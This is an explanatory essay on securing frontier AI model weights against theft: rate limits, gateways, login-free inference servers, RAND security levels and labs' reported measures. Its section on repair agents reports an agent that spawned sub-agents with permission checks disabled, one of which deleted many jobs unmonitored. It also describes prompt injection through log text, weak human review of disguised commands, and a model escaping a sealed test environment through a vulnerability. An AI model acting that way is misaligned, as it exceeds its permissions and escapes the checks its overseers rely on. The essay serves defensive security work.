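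Suppose 300 engineers can log in to the inference servers and another 100 people can read the same weights in a research cluster. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing an account to someone who does, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is about 33%. Removing the 300 engineers' logins reduces it to about 10%, but the research cluster is then the obvious target.

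A laboratory could let most researchers use the production model only through an API, a fixed interface that accepts requests and returns results. Anthropic considered piloting this in February 2026 for research and training as well as ordinary use, according to its *Previous goals*. It also considered studying whether confidential computing could cover a model's whole life. The two projects it chose in April were a simulated high-security research environment and a method of checking which weights produced an output.

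An API wouldn't suit people who study a model's internal workings, because they need far more than its replies, or people who train models, because they have to change the weights. Both groups could work in a separate cluster that fewer people can access and that has stricter limits on outgoing data, and use smaller models for experiments that need a shell. Until a laboratory does something like this, removing logins from the inference fleet still leaves the weights reachable through logins on other machines.

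### The routes that remain

Someone who can't log in could still put malicious code into a release, edit the key policy, tamper with a server, misuse the control plane or exploit a bug in the serving software. Ordinary servers are open to all these attacks too, so removing logins reduces the total number of possible attacks, but many remain.

Most of them are also easier to watch. On a fleet with logins, engineers may open sessions every day, and a session used for theft looks much like one used for repair. Releasing software, editing a policy or opening a server case is a separate event that a second person can check beforehand. The exception is a bug in the serving software, which an attacker can exploit without anyone's approval.

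OpenAI has begun to deal with a similar risk in its research clusters. It now requires stronger isolation for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. It has also designed its network controls so that compromising one program is not enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet. An inference fleet needs the same separation and a limit on how fast data can leave.

### How an outbound limit slows a thief

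A network device outside the server counts the data leaving it and holds back or drops anything above a set rate. The limit has to be outside because an attacker with root on the server could switch off one inside it. At 10 megabytes per second, the 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 takes more than a day:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 105,000 seconds ≈ 29 hours

The same copy took 84 seconds over an unrestricted link. A security team that is watching has a realistic chance of noticing the transfer and cutting the connection within 29 hours. A thief who could first compress the weights to 4 bits each, with some loss of quality, would need only about 15 hours.

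A limit on each server isn't enough, because a thief who controls 100 servers can copy a different part of the weights from each and finish in 17.5 minutes. The laboratory also needs a limit on the whole fleet, which is difficult because that limit must leave room for ordinary replies. If 5,000 servers each produce 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the fleet sends out about 200 megabytes of text per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in under an hour and a half.

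The solution is to let the inference servers send data only to a gateway, a separate machine that handles customers' connections. The gateway can match each reply to a request and limit the reply's length. A thief would then have to pose as a customer and receive the weights disguised as answers. At 100 tokens a second, this would take about 83 years with one account but only about a month with a thousand working together, so the laboratory should also look for groups of accounts that receive unusual output.

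The storage that holds the weights needs its own limits, because new servers must be able to load a model quickly. The laboratory also has to move whole models between sites occasionally. It should use a dedicated route that opens only with a second person's approval, since a permanent exception would give a thief the best way to take the weights out. These measures don't protect the decryption key, because it is small enough to fit in a single reply.

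### Misuse monitoring and Apple's retention rule

Laboratories need records of prompts and replies to catch people who misuse their models. Anthropic says in *Previous goals* that offering every customer "zero data retention", under which it keeps none of their data, would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. According to rud.is, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a cyberattack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic reported finding several compromised customer accounts only by comparing requests over time.

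A laboratory could adopt a design like Apple's Private Cloud Compute and still store prompts to monitor for misuse. Apple's system keeps nothing after it sends a reply, in order to protect users. Deleting prompts does nothing to protect the model's weights, because prompts don't contain them.

The gateway can copy each prompt and reply into a separate store, where the misuse team can read them without an account on the inference servers. The laboratory can therefore still remove every login from those servers. Someone who broke into the store would get no weights but could read a month of customers' conversations, so the laboratory should protect the store too.

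If the customer encrypts prompts so that only the inference server can read them, the gateway can't make the copy. The server would then have to send the records itself, encrypted for the misuse team. A channel limited to 40 kilobytes per second could carry all the text of the replies in the earlier example, though long prompts would need more capacity. A thief who used the whole channel would take about ten months to get the weights out. The laboratory should still use fixed formats for diagnostic logs, as Apple does, because a free-text field could carry the key.

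Some monitoring has to happen on the inference server. OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. Such a classifier needs to run beside the model, but it can be limited to sending out a score or an alert. It also becomes part of the software that must work correctly to keep the weights secret.

### What it costs to run the fleet

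Removing a shell uses no computing power. Confidential mode, which encrypts GPU traffic, can reduce performance considerably, but a laboratory can add it later. OpenAI already accepts overhead of this size for another safeguard. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored.

Engineers' time may be the larger expense. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after April and paused most new product features. This shows a laboratory can find the engineers when it considers the threat urgent enough, though Anthropic was doing much more than removing logins.

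Frequent changes to the serving code are a more serious objection, since each new image needs approval. But engineers can install releases without a login, however often they make them, if they have quick tests, a reliable way to return to an earlier version and reviewers with enough time. The laboratory can also keep code that changes every day on machines that never have readable weights. It would still have to review the software that drives the accelerators, and might have to wait a few days for some improvements.

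Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted they would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much such practices would slow its staff, and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It hasn't published the measurements. Isolated networks are also stricter and probably more disruptive than servers without logins. Several companies already run large models without operator logins, so the drawbacks of doing so are probably acceptable for inference, but it is still unclear whether they are acceptable for research.

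### AI agents that repair servers

An AI agent that can run commands on a production server is an operator, whatever its account is called. If a laboratory removes its engineers' shells but gives one to a repair agent, the server still allows operator access. Anyone who steals the agent's credentials or tricks it with malicious text in a log file can use that shell, and the agent might also do something harmful on its own.

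Laboratories are likely to want such agents. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic says by April 2026 its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older methods of access control and monitoring.

rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report that shows how this can go wrong. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents were covered by monitoring, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs had gone. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record with which to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely block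 the same mistake, though its monitoring still misses some use of sensitive clusters.

Asking a person to approve each command helps less than one might hope. Anthropic's February report says that employees' review of commands from Claude Code, its programming agent, appears weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Employees almost never see a malicious command, so they stop looking carefully. A tired engineer supervising a repair agent at night would probably do no better.

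It is safer to give agents the same short list of commands that human operators have. An agent can read error codes, drain a server, restart it or ask for a replacement, and none of these commands returns the weights. The laboratory should limit how many servers one agent can affect in an hour, because an agent can repeat a mistake across a fleet much faster than a person can. It should also prevent agents from approving new commands they wrote themselves.

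A fixed list still depends on the code that enforces it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment during an evaluation. An agent that can find such flaws might also find one in the administrative API, which is a strong reason to keep the API small and have other models attack it first.

### What RAND recommends

The five security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. The talk *Security* briefly describes three of them. SL1 protects only against amateurs, SL3 protects against cybercrime groups or insiders, and SL5 is for a laboratory that a state has made a priority target. Anthropic's stated protections cover the crime groups in SL3 but not the insiders who can request access to weights.

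In an archived newsletter, RAND recommends that laboratories reduce the number of people who may access the weights, run programmes against insider threats, and hire outsiders to imitate attackers. SecurityWeek reports that RAND also believes confidential computing should be standard. Servers without logins would help laboratories reduce the number of people with access, because repairing the fleet would no longer require access to the weights.

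SL5 demands much more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. It covers cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A laboratory therefore couldn't reach SL5 by changing its server images alone.

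RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for SL5. The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Formal proofs cover the protocols the parts use to communicate. This is a research design, and a laboratory would have to build new data centres to use it. More modest standards may arrive sooner. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on a framework for AI data-centre security.

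Even SL5 protection for weights wouldn't protect everything a rival wants. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how about training is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass on part of it in a brief conversation. A well-funded state might use stolen know-how to train a similar model, but that would take time and a great deal of computing power, whereas stolen weights can be used immediately.

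### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic and OpenAI both described security changes in 2026. The table covers Anthropic's reports and roadmap, and OpenAI's three posts from August and September.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with standing access | In place for systems that contain weights or customers' data, for people and software | Fewer standing privileges in research clusters |
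| Limits on outbound traffic | In place: bandwidth limits, and clusters that block outbound traffic by default | Some controls in place in research clusters, with more under way |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | In place | Not mentioned |
| Stronger encryption of weights | Not among its ten listed controls | Under way for its more capable models |
| Inference in isolated environments | Planned for "the near future" | Not mentioned |
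| Inference servers without operator logins | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The controls described as "in place" are those Anthropic says it has implemented. Anthropic doesn't publish its limit on the rate of outbound data, and according to rud.is, the August report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Withholding these details is reasonable because they could help a thief, but it means outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

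Anthropic's roadmap also sets public goals with dates, which the company says may change. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI models. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete most of a long list of security improvements, which now includes the physical security of its data centres and the security of its servers.

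OpenAI's wording is less specific. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company is implementing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" but doesn't explain what these are. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the company has added isolation and network controls to its training infrastructure. Those changes mainly help contain models that attack other systems. They should also slow anyone trying to send weights out of a research cluster, but they don't show who can log in to the servers that run ChatGPT.

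Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, benefits from Google's existing controls on shell access and on what may run in production, though both have exceptions. Google's promise of no shell access on Private AI Compute is stronger, but it covers only one of the services that run Gemini and concerns users' data.

### An order of adoption

A laboratory doesn't have to do everything at once. The following order starts with measures that help against the most attackers for the least disruption:

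1. Block outbound traffic by default and limit the rest, on storage as well as servers. This turns a copy that takes 84 seconds into one that takes a day or more, including for thieves whose way in the laboratory hasn't noticed.
2. Find every readable copy of the weights, delete those that nobody needs, and remove standing access to the others for people and AI agents. Each deleted copy is one fewer place to defend.
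3. Take shells, consoles and debuggers out of the images for one inference cluster, replace them with a short list of commands, and give engineers a debug image with stand-in weights. Extend this to the other clusters once repairs work well. A stolen operator's account then no longer gives access to the weights in memory.
4. Encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to approved images, with two people required for any change to the key policy. Until this step, an engineer who can start a different image can put the shell back.
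5. Reduce the software that handles readable weights, and have two people review every change to it. A dishonest developer then needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer.
6. Move most researchers to an API and the rest to a small, separate cluster. This removes what is by now probably the easiest remaining way for an insider to copy the weights.
7. Add confidential GPU modes, a list of approved machines and stricter control of repairs. These measures make theft harder for cloud providers' staff and data-centre technicians, though a state with people inside the building may still succeed.

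Laboratories should start work on the research cluster early, because it is likely to take the longest. Anthropic says that it already limits outbound traffic and has reduced standing access. The isolated inference environments it plans would be a good place to remove logins. Its engineers could build those servers without a shell from the start, so that nobody comes to depend on one.
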